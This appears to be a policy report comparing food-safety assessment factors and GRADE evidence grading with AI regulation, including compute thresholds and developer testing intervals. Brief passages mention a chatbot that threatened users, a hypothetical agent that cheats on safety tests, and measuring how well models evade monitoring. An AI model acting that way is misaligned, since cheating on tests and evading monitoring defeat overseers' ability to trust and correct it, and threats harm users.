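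Suppose researchers fed rats a food additive for 90 days, at 200, 600 or 1,800 mg per kilogram of feed, and found slight liver damage even at 200. They did not record how much the rats ate, so assessors use EFSA's default value of 0.09 to convert the concentration into a dose.

| Step | Calculation | Result (mg per kg of body weight per day) |
|---|---|---|
| Convert feed concentration to dose | 200 × 0.09 | 18 |
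| No harmless dose, and doses three times apart | 18 ÷ 3 | 6 |
| Study of 90 days | 6 ÷ 2 | 3 |
| From rats to people | 3 ÷ 10 | 0.3 |
| From average to sensitive people | 0.3 ÷ 10 | 0.03 |

The assessors divided the rats' dose by a combined factor of 600, which gives an acceptable intake of 0.03 mg per kilogram, or 2.1 mg a day for a 70 kg adult. Cautious defaults give companies a reason to do more research. If the manufacturer showed that people and rats process the additive in the same way, the factor of 4 would become 1 and the acceptable intake would rise to 0.12 mg per kilogram.

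Some of these factors have better support than others. Bennekou and colleagues cite an analysis of 289 evaluations of pesticide ingredients, in which the no-effect level in rats was on average 2.5 times as high in 90-day studies as in long-term ones. For a quarter of the substances, it was more than 5.1 times as high. These figures suggest that a factor of 2 is too small, but the choice of doses affects the comparison, as does the fact that rats eat less relative to their weight as they grow. In well-designed studies, the ratio was closer to 1.

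### Substances with almost no data

Many substances don't even have a 90-day study. Food packaging, for example, can release traces of chemicals that nobody has tested on animals. Assessors can then use the threshold of toxicological concern, an intake so low that harm is unlikely even if the substance is among the more poisonous of its type.

Ian Munro and colleagues derived the main thresholds in 1996 from animal studies of 613 chemicals, sorted into three classes by chemical structure. In the class with the most worrying structures, 95% of the chemicals had a no-effect level above 0.15 mg per kilogram of body weight per day. Dividing this by the usual factor of 100 gives 0.0015 mg per kilogram, or 0.09 mg a day for a person weighing 60 kg. The threshold for the least worrying class is 20 times as high. Substances that might damage genes have a separate threshold, 600 times lower than the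 one for the most worrying class.

An assessor who knows a chemical's structure and roughly how much of it people consume can therefore often judge it a low concern without a new animal test. EFSA excludes several groups from the method, including metals, substances that build up in the body and some very potent carcinogens, because data from the tested chemicals predict their toxicity poorly.

### The protection a factor provides

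Experts have traditionally defined an acceptable daily intake as one "without appreciable risk", but Martin and colleagues point out that nobody ever gave "appreciable" a number. In 2014, the World Health Organization's chemical safety programme published a method for calculating how much protection the factors provide. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects* (Chiu and Slob, 2015) describes a general approach to such calculations. Under the WHO method, assessors state the size of the effect, the share of people who may suffer it and how sure they want to be. For example, a limit might be the dose at which, with 95% probability, no more than 1% of people would have liver damage of a given severity.

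Assessors then replace each fixed factor with a probability distribution. *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* describes an early proposal to assume that the factor a substance really needs is about 3 in a typical case and below 10 in 95% of cases. If two such factors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their product is below about 51 in 95% of cases and below 100 in 99%. With four such factors, multiplying the fixed values of 10 gives 10,000, although 1,000 would be enough in 95% of cases.

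Multiplying independent cautious factors makes the result more cautious than any single factor. If assessors don't know whether or how the two factors are related, probability bounds analysis still shows that a combined factor of 100 is enough in at least 90% of cases, because each factor has a 5% chance of being too small.

EFSA wants to make such calculations once for each procedure instead of for every substance. Benford and colleagues call an assessment standardised if a fixed procedure covers every step, as is common for pesticides and other products that need approval. Calibrating the procedure means checking how much protection it provides, given the uncertainties present in every assessment.

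For example, officials might want a 95% probability that a limit is protective, and experts might judge that the procedure provides 97% when the studies follow the official guidelines. Assessors of a new pesticide with ordinary studies would then only have to report that they found no unusual uncertainties. If a study had too few animals, they would need to judge whether the extra two percentage points covered the problem. If the problem were more serious, they would have to assess the substance individually.

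### Too cautious or not cautious enough

People who consider the factor of 100 excessive argue that it combines several worst cases. The 99% calculated above supports their argument, but that figure depends on 10 being a high value for each factor. If 10 were a typical value, 100 would be enough for only half of all substances.

Martin and colleagues think the two default factors of 10 are closer to adequate than to worst-case values. Renwick used a factor of 4 for toxicokinetic differences between species, but his limited data would have justified 10 for those differences alone. His figure for differences between people relied on data from healthy adults, which are a poor guide to newborn babies or sick people. A dose identified as a no-effect level may still have effects, because a small study can miss them. In some cases the true effect at that dose has been as large as 25%. People also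 take in many chemicals at once, and the two default factors no longer include any allowance for this.

Defenders can reply that assessors may depart from the defaults, and often do. Bennekou and colleagues let assessors use any other value if they explain it, and expect substance-specific data to replace a default wherever such data exist. This answers the complaint that one number can't suit every chemical, but only for chemicals with such data. For the rest, the best defence of a fixed factor is that it applies equally to all companies and prevents bargaining over each limit.

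Bennekou and colleagues kept the default factor of 100 in October 2026 but asked for an international expert group to re-examine it. EFSA can't easily change it alone because regulators around the world use the same number, so an arbitrary choice from 1954 has become very hard to revise. Similar numbers chosen for AI could become just as hard to change.

### The AI Act's training threshold

The European Union's AI Act also uses a fixed number in place of a full assessment. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if training it took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also classify models below the threshold as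 posing a systemic risk.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

Like the threshold of toxicological concern, the 10²⁵ figure is used to decide which cases deserve a closer look. Munro's thresholds come from a distribution of known harms, but the 10²⁵ figure relies instead on the assumption that models with more training are more capable, and that more capable models are more dangerous.

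The first part of this assumption has become less reliable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed on 4 December that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these were more capable than any earlier model. He attributes this efficiency to rapid progress in algorithms. The year before, Anthropic had told the writer Ethan Mollick (quoted in Willison, 2025) that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model but that future models would be much bigger.

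SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish concluded that the law could therefore miss some of the most capable models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ instead. It believes this would affect it more than most of its competitors because it trains models more efficiently than they do.

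The disclosure is less damaging to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, because the "considerably less" than 10²⁶ that Anthropic used for many models could still be more than 10²⁵. But any fixed threshold becomes outdated. If better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model with 10²⁵ operations after about two years, so lowering the threshold tenfold would gain regulators only that long. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold as technology advances, which is easier than getting worldwide agreement on a new assessment factor.

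A training compute threshold can also be too cautious. As computing becomes cheaper, more companies will use over 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train models that are no more capable than others already in wide use.

### Margins in developers' safety frameworks

AI developers have also set margins. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without enough safeguards, such as the ability to help a novice build a biological weapon. Developers need to notice such a capability before a model fully has it, so they have to decide how often to test.

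Early frameworks set the interval between tests in effective compute, the number of training operations adjusted for better algorithms. A model trained with twice the operations and algorithms three times as efficient has six times the effective compute. OpenAI's first framework called for tests at every doubling in 2023. Anthropic's first policy, published the same year, required them at every fourfold increase and at least every three months. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of further training. The companies had little data to show which interval was short enough, and OpenAI dropped its fixed multiple in 2025.

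A margin set in months covers more change when progress speeds up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that its index of the best models' capabilities has risen 90% faster since April 2024, so a six-month gap between tests would now leave nearly twice as much progress unexamined. AISI has shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks, which also suggests faster progress.

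Margins in effective compute avoid this problem only if developers can measure the efficiency of their algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that an improvement may help large models much more than small ones. In his invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer who measured the gain on small models would greatly underestimate the difference in effective compute between the next large model and the last one.

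By late 2026 the companies were discussing a different measure. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would not cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models.

Later training can make a model much more capable without changing this loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives the example of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Anthropic instead proposes combining tests of the finished model with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to developing its successors.

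### Data that could calibrate an AI default

To calibrate a training threshold as Munro calibrated his, researchers would need each past model's release date, the number of operations used across all stages of its training, and its results on a common set of tests for dangerous capabilities. They could then calculate what share of the models that passed a given test were below the threshold.

Anthropic's disclosure helps, but it gives only an upper limit for "most" models and doesn't name them. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward good answers. Outsiders still have to guess the rest. One commenter there had estimated 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Anthropic's Opus 4 models and now thinks several of them used fewer than 10²⁶. An error that large would put a model on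 the wrong side of California's threshold.

For margins, researchers would need to know how much each capability grew between tests and how often that growth exceeded the margin. If it exceeded the margin once in 20 intervals, the margin would seem to work 95% of the time, but with so few cases, the true failure rate could be as high as 25%. Munro had 613 chemicals, and their toxicity does not change from year to year. Researchers would have to repeat any calibration for AI regularly, and old models would gradually become less useful for it.

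Developers already hold much of the necessary data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how outsiders might use it. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, partly to avoid helping competitors, but METR could still publish its main conclusions. An independent body could similarly calibrate a threshold from several companies' confidential records and publish only the result, though readers would have to trust that body.

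None of this would produce a default for the example claim, because a model's training does not determine how much money it can lose. The threshold of toxicological concern suggests limiting exposure instead when the hazard is unknown. A regulator could exempt an agent from individual assessment if the agent could not cause more than $1 million of damage, however it behaved. At least 100 such agents would have to fail for the same reason within 30 days to cause a $100 million incident. The limit would be fairly easy to enforce for payments, but much harder for an agent that can delete a company's records.

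## Recommending action on low-certainty evidence

Limiting what AI agents can spend would cost companies money, while the evidence that agents will cause a very large loss has very low certainty. Medical panels often have to give advice in similar situations. GRADE gives them some flexibility because it rates the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence.

### From certainty to strength

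A strong recommendation means that nearly all informed patients would want the treatment, while a conditional (or weak) one means that most would but many would not. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) adds that governments can usually adopt a strong recommendation as policy but should expect substantial debate about a conditional one.

High certainty doesn't guarantee a strong recommendation. In one of the handbook's examples, randomised trials show that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy gives people with inoperable lung cancer a few more months of life. Some patients would not accept the side effects for that extra time, so a panel may make only a conditional recommendation.

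*Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) lists the main considerations for an individual patient as the balance of benefits and harms, the certainty of the evidence and the patient's values. Cost, feasibility, acceptability and fairness matter more when the advice is for a whole population, as it would be for an AI regulator.

Values can change the advice even when everyone agrees on the figures. *GRADE guidelines* (Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues, 2013) describes an American panel that counted one stroke as equal to three serious bleeds in the stomach or bowel. By that rule, a drug that prevents 10 strokes and causes 20 such bleeds does more good than harm, but a patient who feared a stroke and a bleed equally would refuse it.

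Guyatt's rule is that recommendations based on low-certainty evidence should be conditional "under all but special circumstances". Panels should still give advice in most cases, because doctors have to treat their patients anyway and rarely have time to study the evidence as closely as a panel does.

### The five exceptions

GRADE accepts a strong recommendation on low-certainty evidence in five situations. According to Schünemann and colleagues, the panel in each situation would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. The avian flu example in the table comes from MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline writers. The other examples come from the handbook.

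| Situation | Example | Strong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| A life is in danger and a treatment might help | Oseltamivir may help people with avian flu, judging from its effect on seasonal flu | For the drug |
| The benefit is uncertain, but the harm or cost is not | Head-to-toe scans might find cancers early, but they are expensive and can do harm | Against the scans |
| Two options seem equally good, and one is clearly less harmful or costly | For a stomach lymphoma linked to a bacterium, antibiotics seem to work as well as radiation or surgery and do less harm | For antibiotics |
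| Two options are known to be equally good, and one may be more harmful | Several drugs control blood pressure equally well in pregnancy, but ACE inhibitors may have worse side effects | Against ACE inhibitors |
| An option might cause catastrophic harm | Testosterone strengthens bones and muscles, but might be dangerous for men with prostate cancer | Against testosterone |

In a life-threatening situation, a panel may even accept a known harm for an uncertain benefit. For example, high-certainty evidence shows that amphotericin is more toxic than the alternative treatment for a fungal infection that has spread through the body. Only low-certainty evidence suggests that it saves more lives, but a panel can still strongly recommend it because the infection may kill the patient.

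The second situation has the same pattern of evidence but leads to the opposite advice. MAGICapp's example is a combination of azathioprine and prednisone for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. An international panel strongly recommended against it because the benefit was uncertain and the harm substantial, even though the disease is often fatal. Panels therefore can't rely on certainty ratings alone and have to judge whether the harm is tolerable given what the treatment might prevent.

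Where catastrophic harm is possible, the advice is to avoid something, such as testosterone for men with prostate cancer. That advice would save lives if the worry about testosterone is right, and would deny the men a moderate benefit if it is mistaken. The handbook describes this exception as applying when the benefits are modest and well established. MAGICapp allows benefits of any size and certainty, which would make the exception much easier to apply to AI.

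### How often panels follow the rules

Panels make strong recommendations on weak evidence far more often than these exceptions allow. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) found that 160 of the 289 strong recommendations in WHO guidelines that used GRADE between 2007 and 2012 were based on evidence of low or very low certainty.

In *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence (study quality)*, Alexander, Brito and colleagues (2016) then checked these 160 recommendations against the five situations. Only 25 fitted. In another 33 cases the panel had rated the evidence too low, and 29 were good practice statements, meaning advice so well supported by indirect evidence that panels need not grade it. The remaining 73 should have been conditional. One of these was to massage the uterus to treat bleeding after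 childbirth, although this might delay more effective treatment.

Of the 25 that fitted, 10 concerned possible catastrophic harm, 8 concerned a choice between apparently equivalent options, and 7 concerned a life-threatening situation (Alexander, 2015, *Clinical practice and public health guidelines*).

Later studies found very different shares. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) examined the guidelines of American heart and cancer specialists. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) examined Ireland's national guidelines. *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines* compared guidelines that used GRADE with guidelines for traditional Chinese medicine.

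| Guidelines | Strong recommendations on weak evidence | Number that fitted an exception |
|---|---|---|
| WHO, 2007–2012 | 160 | 25 (16%) |
| American heart specialists, 2013–2021 | 232 | 26 (11%) |
| American cancer specialists, 2012–2021 | 122 | 40 (33%) |
| Ireland, 2019–2022 | 78 | 55 (71%) |
| Guidelines using GRADE | 104 | 91 (88%) |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 504 | 19 (4%) |

Subject matter explains part of the spread, since half of the Irish guidelines were about emergencies, where the life-threatening exception often applies. But none of the Irish panels cited an exception. Chong and colleagues worked out afterwards which one might apply, and a generous reader can find a justification the panel never considered. Chong and colleagues also give slightly different counts, 55 in the text and 57 in a table.

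The American societies call a recommendation "consensus based" when it relies mainly on expert opinion, usually because the evidence is poor. The heart specialists made 58% of their consensus recommendations strong, and 38% of their other recommendations on weak evidence. Of the 115 strong consensus recommendations, 113 were in favour of doing something. Three of GRADE's five exceptions usually lead to advice against an option, so these panels were rarely being cautious.

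### Why panels do it

Alexander interviewed 13 people who had worked on WHO guidelines, mostly panel chairs. Several feared that governments would ignore conditional advice, and one said it "isn't worth the paper it is written on". Another expected officials with tight budgets to discard the weak recommendations and keep the strong ones. A third argued that all global advice depends on local money and staff, so it makes little sense to call only some of it conditional.

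Some panels were also more certain than their ratings suggested. One gave a very low rating to the evidence for giving a preventive tuberculosis drug to children with HIV because no trials were directly applicable. The chair agreed with Alexander's team that trials in adults justified a moderate rating.

GRADE's defenders reply that panels in this position should correct the rating. Otherwise, Yao and colleagues argue, busy doctors will read a strong recommendation as "just do it", and patients may receive treatments they would have refused if they had known how uncertain the benefit was. A strong recommendation can also discourage the trials that would settle the question.

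The panels are probably right that governments are more likely to act on strong recommendations. Chong and colleagues cite a finding that countries adopt the WHO's strong recommendations more often than its conditional ones. But if panels call their advice strong to get attention, governments can no longer tell which advice has good evidence behind it.

### EFSA leaves the decision to officials

EFSA's experts avoid this temptation because they leave decisions about how to handle a risk to risk managers, mainly at the European Commission and in national governments. In the fertiliser assessment, for example, the Commission had to decide whether a 10–34% chance that the treatment of feathers would fail was acceptable. Bengio and colleagues similarly make no specific policy recommendations in their report on AI safety.

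An official can act on a low probability without an exception. Suppose the official accepts the invented range of 3–21% from the example claim's three parts. Since the loss would be at least $100 million, the expected loss over three years is at least $3 million at the bottom of the range and $21 million at the top. A safeguard that halved the probability would be worth at least $1.5 million at the bottom and $10.5 million at the top. The official could approve one that cost $1 million, but for one that cost $5 million, the official would need a narrower range or an estimate of how far losses might exceed $100 million.

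The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the safeguard would halve the risk. To check it, the official needs a second probability for the same claim, estimated with the safeguard in place. A GRADE panel has to consider what the measure would achieve and cost before making any recommendation.

EFSA's experts could still exaggerate a probability to get officials to act, but others could compare that number with later events, which they can't do with the word "strong".

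### Do AI precautions fit the exceptions?

The life-threatening exception fits AI hazards less well than it fits avian flu. A doctor treating avian flu knows the patient is in danger and is unsure only about the drug. With the example claim, both the danger and the effect of any safeguard are uncertain.

The exception for possible catastrophic harm fits better, because the danger it covers is also uncertain. A panel could strongly recommend that a bank not let a new agent make large payments unsupervised if allowing it would save only a few hours of staff time. The handbook's version of the exception would not support a ban on all AI agents, because their total benefits may be much more than modest.

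A ban might even qualify for a strong recommendation against it because, like head-to-toe scans, it would have an uncertain benefit and a high, fairly certain cost. But under MAGICapp's broader definition, a panel could treat the agents as the risky intervention and strongly recommend the ban. The recommendation would then depend on whether the panel called the ban or the agents the intervention, so the panel should assess the proposal both ways before claiming an exception.

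The two exceptions about equivalent options are easier to apply. If a company's own trials show that two agents do a job equally well, but one cheats far more often in safety tests, the company loses nothing by choosing the other, and it doesn't need to know how often cheating leads to large losses. Similarly, if two safeguards seem to work equally well, a panel can strongly recommend the one that is clearly cheaper.

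A requirement to report incidents doesn't closely match any of the five situations, but it passes the test of regret on which they are based. Companies will have filled in some unnecessary forms if agents prove harmless, but if agents prove harmful, officials will have the register of losses that assessors of the example claim lack today.

The WHO used a similar argument about antibiotics and other antimicrobials in farm animals, which can breed resistant bacteria that spread to people. *World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines on use of medically important antimicrobials* (Aidara-Kane, Angulo and colleagues, 2018) reports three strong recommendations on low-certainty evidence: that farmers use less of these drugs overall, stop using them to speed up growth, and, with some exceptions, stop using them to prevent disease in healthy animals. The WHO panel expected large benefits for human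 health and found little evidence of serious drawbacks. But it also had a review of 177 studies that consistently linked restrictions to less resistance, and no AI safeguard has comparable support.

### How much evidence AI policy needs

The case for acting early is strongest for rules that produce evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the label is process regulation. Casper et al. accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to introduce process rules sooner.

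They list 15 such measures, including registering advanced models, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. In February 2025, they found that only the EU, of the seven jurisdictions they compared, had enacted a full requirement to report incidents.

Part of the argument for acting on low-certainty evidence is that the evidence is missing for systematic reasons. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could later use in court. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

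Casper and colleagues also quote their opponents. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argue in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy. The investor Martin Casado would keep existing rules until researchers understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems.

These critics have a good point about costly measures, because almost any hazard can be called catastrophic. Medical panels already stretch GRADE's exceptions. *Metformin in the management of antipsychotic-induced weight gain in adults with psychosis* defends making strong recommendations without high-quality evidence partly by citing an exception for "potentially serious threats to health", a much broader category than life-threatening situations. GRADE at least requires some evidence of the danger,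 and a panel on AI could also require a minimum probability.

Casper and colleagues reply that tobacco and fossil fuel companies also called for more evidence, and delayed action for years. This is a fair warning about motives, but the danger proved real in all of these examples. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of Bommasani's co-authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't refute its argument.

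The two sides disagree less about incident reporting, which Bommasani and his co-authors also want, though Casper and colleagues object that the Bommasani article doesn't say what regulators should do about it. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering models "practically negligible" but give no figures. One registration form may be little work, but 15 requirements could burden a small developer, and a GRADE panel would want an estimate of that burden before making a strong recommendation.

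For costlier measures, GRADE has an option between approval and a ban. A panel may recommend using a treatment only in research if the evidence is insufficient and further studies could greatly reduce the uncertainty and would be worth their cost. The panel should then specify the questions the studies need to answer. A regulator could similarly allow agents to control large sums only in monitored trials that record how often they exceed their limits and how much money this loses.

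## Checking whether raters agree and ratings hold up

A rating of "very low" can decide whether a panel may strongly recommend a safeguard, so it matters whether a second panel would give the same rating. Researchers call this reliability. Validity, whether the ratings turn out to be right, needs separate tests because two panels can agree and both be wrong, just as two bathroom scales from the same faulty batch can both read five kilograms too high.

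### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which two raters give the same answer, but some of that agreement may be luck. Cohen's kappa, which *Beyond kappa* sets out, compares the observed agreement with what we would expect if each rater had handed out the same mix of labels at random:

> Kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

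Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Suppose two assessors sort the evidence on 100 AI hazards into "very low" and "low or better". The table shows two possible results, with the disagreements split evenly in each.

| | Evenly split evidence | Mostly weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "very low" | 45 | 90 |
| Both say "low or better" | 45 | 0 |
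| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In the second case, each assessor calls 95 of the 100 hazards "very low". Two people doing that at random would both say "very low" about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so kappa is about zero even though the assessors agree on 90 hazards.

The low kappa is partly fair, because the assessors never agreed on which hazards had better evidence. But most of the evidence may have been very weak, and the assessors may have recognised this. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* points out that kappa cannot reflect agreement that comes from expertise in such cases. In the scenarios examined in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the problem became evident once more than 60% of cases fell into one category. An alternative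 called AC1, which assumes less chance agreement when one label dominates, was much less affected. It would be 0.80 in the first case above and 0.89 in the second. Most AI hazards would probably get the same low GRADE rating, so anyone testing GRADE's reliability on them should publish the raw counts as well as a coefficient.

Simple kappa also treats every disagreement as equally serious. Suppose one rater gives four bodies of evidence the ratings very low, low, moderate and high. A second rater agrees about the last three but rates the first one low. Kappa is 0.67, and it would be the same if the second rater had rated the first one high.

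The intraclass correlation does distinguish these cases. It measures the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the things being rated rather than between raters. If we number GRADE's levels from 1 to 4, the correlation is about 0.90 when the raters are one level apart on the first body of evidence and only 0.13 when they are three levels apart. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen warn in *Intraclass correlation* (2019) that the simplest version, used here, is misleading if one rater is consistently stricter than the other.

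### How often GRADE's raters agree

GRADE's structure seems to help raters agree. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, asked 10 students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group to rate the evidence on 16 outcomes, after two training exercises. Everyone first recorded an overall impression and then used GRADE. Reliability for two raters rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members. Some of the increase may have come from looking at the same evidence a second time.

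Reliability rose further with three or four raters, to between 0.74 and 0.84. These figures fit the usual formula for averaging several people's ratings, which would put a single rater's reliability at about 0.5.

Two other studies found much less agreement. Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, had pairs of experienced reviewers rate the evidence in three medical reviews, on a lung infection in infants, torn shoulder tendons and pain after hip fractures. Berkman, Lohr and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability Testing of the AHRQ EPC Approach*, gave 22 experienced reviewers ten exercises on drugs for depression and rheumatoid arthritis. Both teams used a US government agency's slightly modified version of GRADE. For Hartling's reviews, the table gives kappa, or the percentage of matching answers where the team could not calculate kappa. For Berkman's exercises, it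 gives AC1.

| Judgement | Lung infection | Shoulder | Hip | Berkman: randomised trials | Berkman: observational studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Inconsistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Indirectness | 41% | 100% | 100% | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Imprecision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Overall rating | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 | 0.22 | Not rated separately |

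By the labels that both teams used, anything up to 0.20 is "slight" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial".

Raters agreed most when they had a rule to follow. To judge inconsistency, Hartling's reviewers relied heavily on a standard statistic for how much study results vary, treating results as inconsistent above 50% and consistent below 20%. To judge imprecision, they needed a threshold for an important effect, but many medical fields have no accepted threshold. They also struggled when nobody had combined the studies into a single estimate, because they had no confidence interval to compare with a threshold.

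Observational studies were hard to rate because the reviewers had no rule for converting quality scores from 0 to 9 into three levels of bias. They also disagreed about when to use the lowest certainty rating. Some thought even one study was enough for "low" and kept "very low" for questions with no evidence. An assessor who took that view would rate the example claim "low" instead of the "very low" given in the earlier section on tests of current models. Stricter or more lenient scoring can also change ratings elsewhere, as it did for all eight properties in Uuk and colleagues' review of loss of control.

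The difficulty of the material probably explains much of the gap between Mustafa's results and Berkman's. Mustafa's raters worked with evidence that someone had already combined statistically. Berkman's team combined the evidence for only one of the ten exercises, and agreement on that exercise was substantial. The team's later article on the same test, *Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence* (2013), singles out three other sources of difficulty: mixtures of trials and observational studies, outcomes that different studies measured differently, and evidence that seemed to show no difference between treatments. At least the first two would usually be present in evidence about AI agents.

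Berkman's more experienced reviewers tended to agree more on the separate judgements but less on the overall rating. The guidance let reviewers combine the separate judgements in their own way, and agreement on those judgements did not predict agreement on the overall rating.

Discussion can bring two colleagues to the same rating, but another pair may still settle on a different one. In Berkman's study, pairs of colleagues gave the same overall rating about 46% of the time and then settled their differences. Agreement between different pairs was then 0.24, only slightly above the 0.20 between individuals before discussion. Mustafa and colleagues found no improvement from consensus ratings.

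Later results are also mixed. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development, and Evaluation and Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis*, tested 13 assessors on network meta-analyses, which compare many treatments at once, including some that no trial has compared directly. Agreement with GRADE ranged from 0.49 to 0.70. With CINeMA, a rival method, it ranged from 0.73 down to 0.02 for the largest and most complex network. GRADE was also slow, taking a median of 160 to 481 minutes per network. Agreement can also depend on which two raters are compared. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, a review of other reviews, one reviewer's GRADE ratings had a kappa of 0.5 with one colleague, 0.75 with another and 1.00 with a third.

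Training raises agreement, at least in the short term. In *The impact of an online course on agreement rates*, Dorneles, Stein and colleagues (2024) enrolled 65 Brazilian researchers in an eight-week course on GRADE, and 48 finished it. Afterwards they agreed more with one another and with a standard answer. The study had no untrained comparison group, and participants rated different reviews before and after the course, so easier material could explain some of the change.

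### Automating the rating

If raters agree best when they have rules, software could apply the rules for them. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes GRADErater, an official tool that the GRADE Working Group is developing. The team used official guidance to write decision rules for each reason for rating down, and GRADE experts checked them. A first version is online, and the team is now testing its rules and interface. The revised version will go to the GRADE Working Group for formal approval. Generative AI functions will come later. The plan requires transparency and human oversight.

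Rules can reproduce many human ratings. Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026) checked automated ratings against reviewers' consensus on 374 treatment comparisons. The automated ratings matched the consensus in all 292 comparisons that had only a single study. For the other 82, the overall ratings matched 96% of the time. Most of the comparisons were fairly simple, though, because a single study can't be inconsistent with itself.

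Reviewers still have to make the choices that the rules depend on. Guyatt (2026), who is working with colleagues on a separate AI tool for Core GRADE, writes in *GRADE Meets AI* that reviewers must specify, among other things, the question, the threshold, the smallest important difference for each outcome, and how much weight high-risk studies may have before users rate down. Guyatt expects AI to speed up the work without taking it over, and considers the step from evidence to recommendations well beyond current AI.

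Software that follows fixed rules is perfectly reliable, because the same inputs always produce the same answer. Using it would remove one source of disagreement about AI hazards. But the rules require a set of comparable studies of an intervention, and the example claim has no combined estimate to feed into them. Assessors would have to supply most of the judgements themselves, and Hartling's and Berkman's reviewers disagreed on those judgements.

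### Whether higher-rated results change less

Nobody knows the true effect of most treatments, so researchers usually test GRADE's validity by checking whether estimates stay the same as new studies arrive. Gartlehner, Sommer and colleagues (2015), in *Grades for quality of evidence were associated with distinct likelihoods*, first asked 244 people who write or use medical reviews what they expected. On average, they thought an estimate rated high had at least an 86% chance of not changing substantially. The minimums were 61% for moderate and 34% for low, and the researchers had set the minimum for very low at zero.

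Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, then compared such expectations with what happened. They took 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane reviewers had rated high and combined only the first few studies of each, then added a few more, and so on. This produced 160 summaries of what reviewers would have known at earlier dates. Thirteen professional reviewers rated the summaries, two to each, without knowing the final results, and their ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.56. An early estimate counted as stable if it was similar in size to the final one and equally significant statistically.

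Only 17 estimates were rated high, and 12 or 13 of them (71–76%) were stable, depending on how strictly the team defined "similar". Users had expected at least 86%. Estimates rated moderate were stable about as often as users expected. Of those rated very low, 54% were stable even under the strictest definition, although users had expected a third at most.

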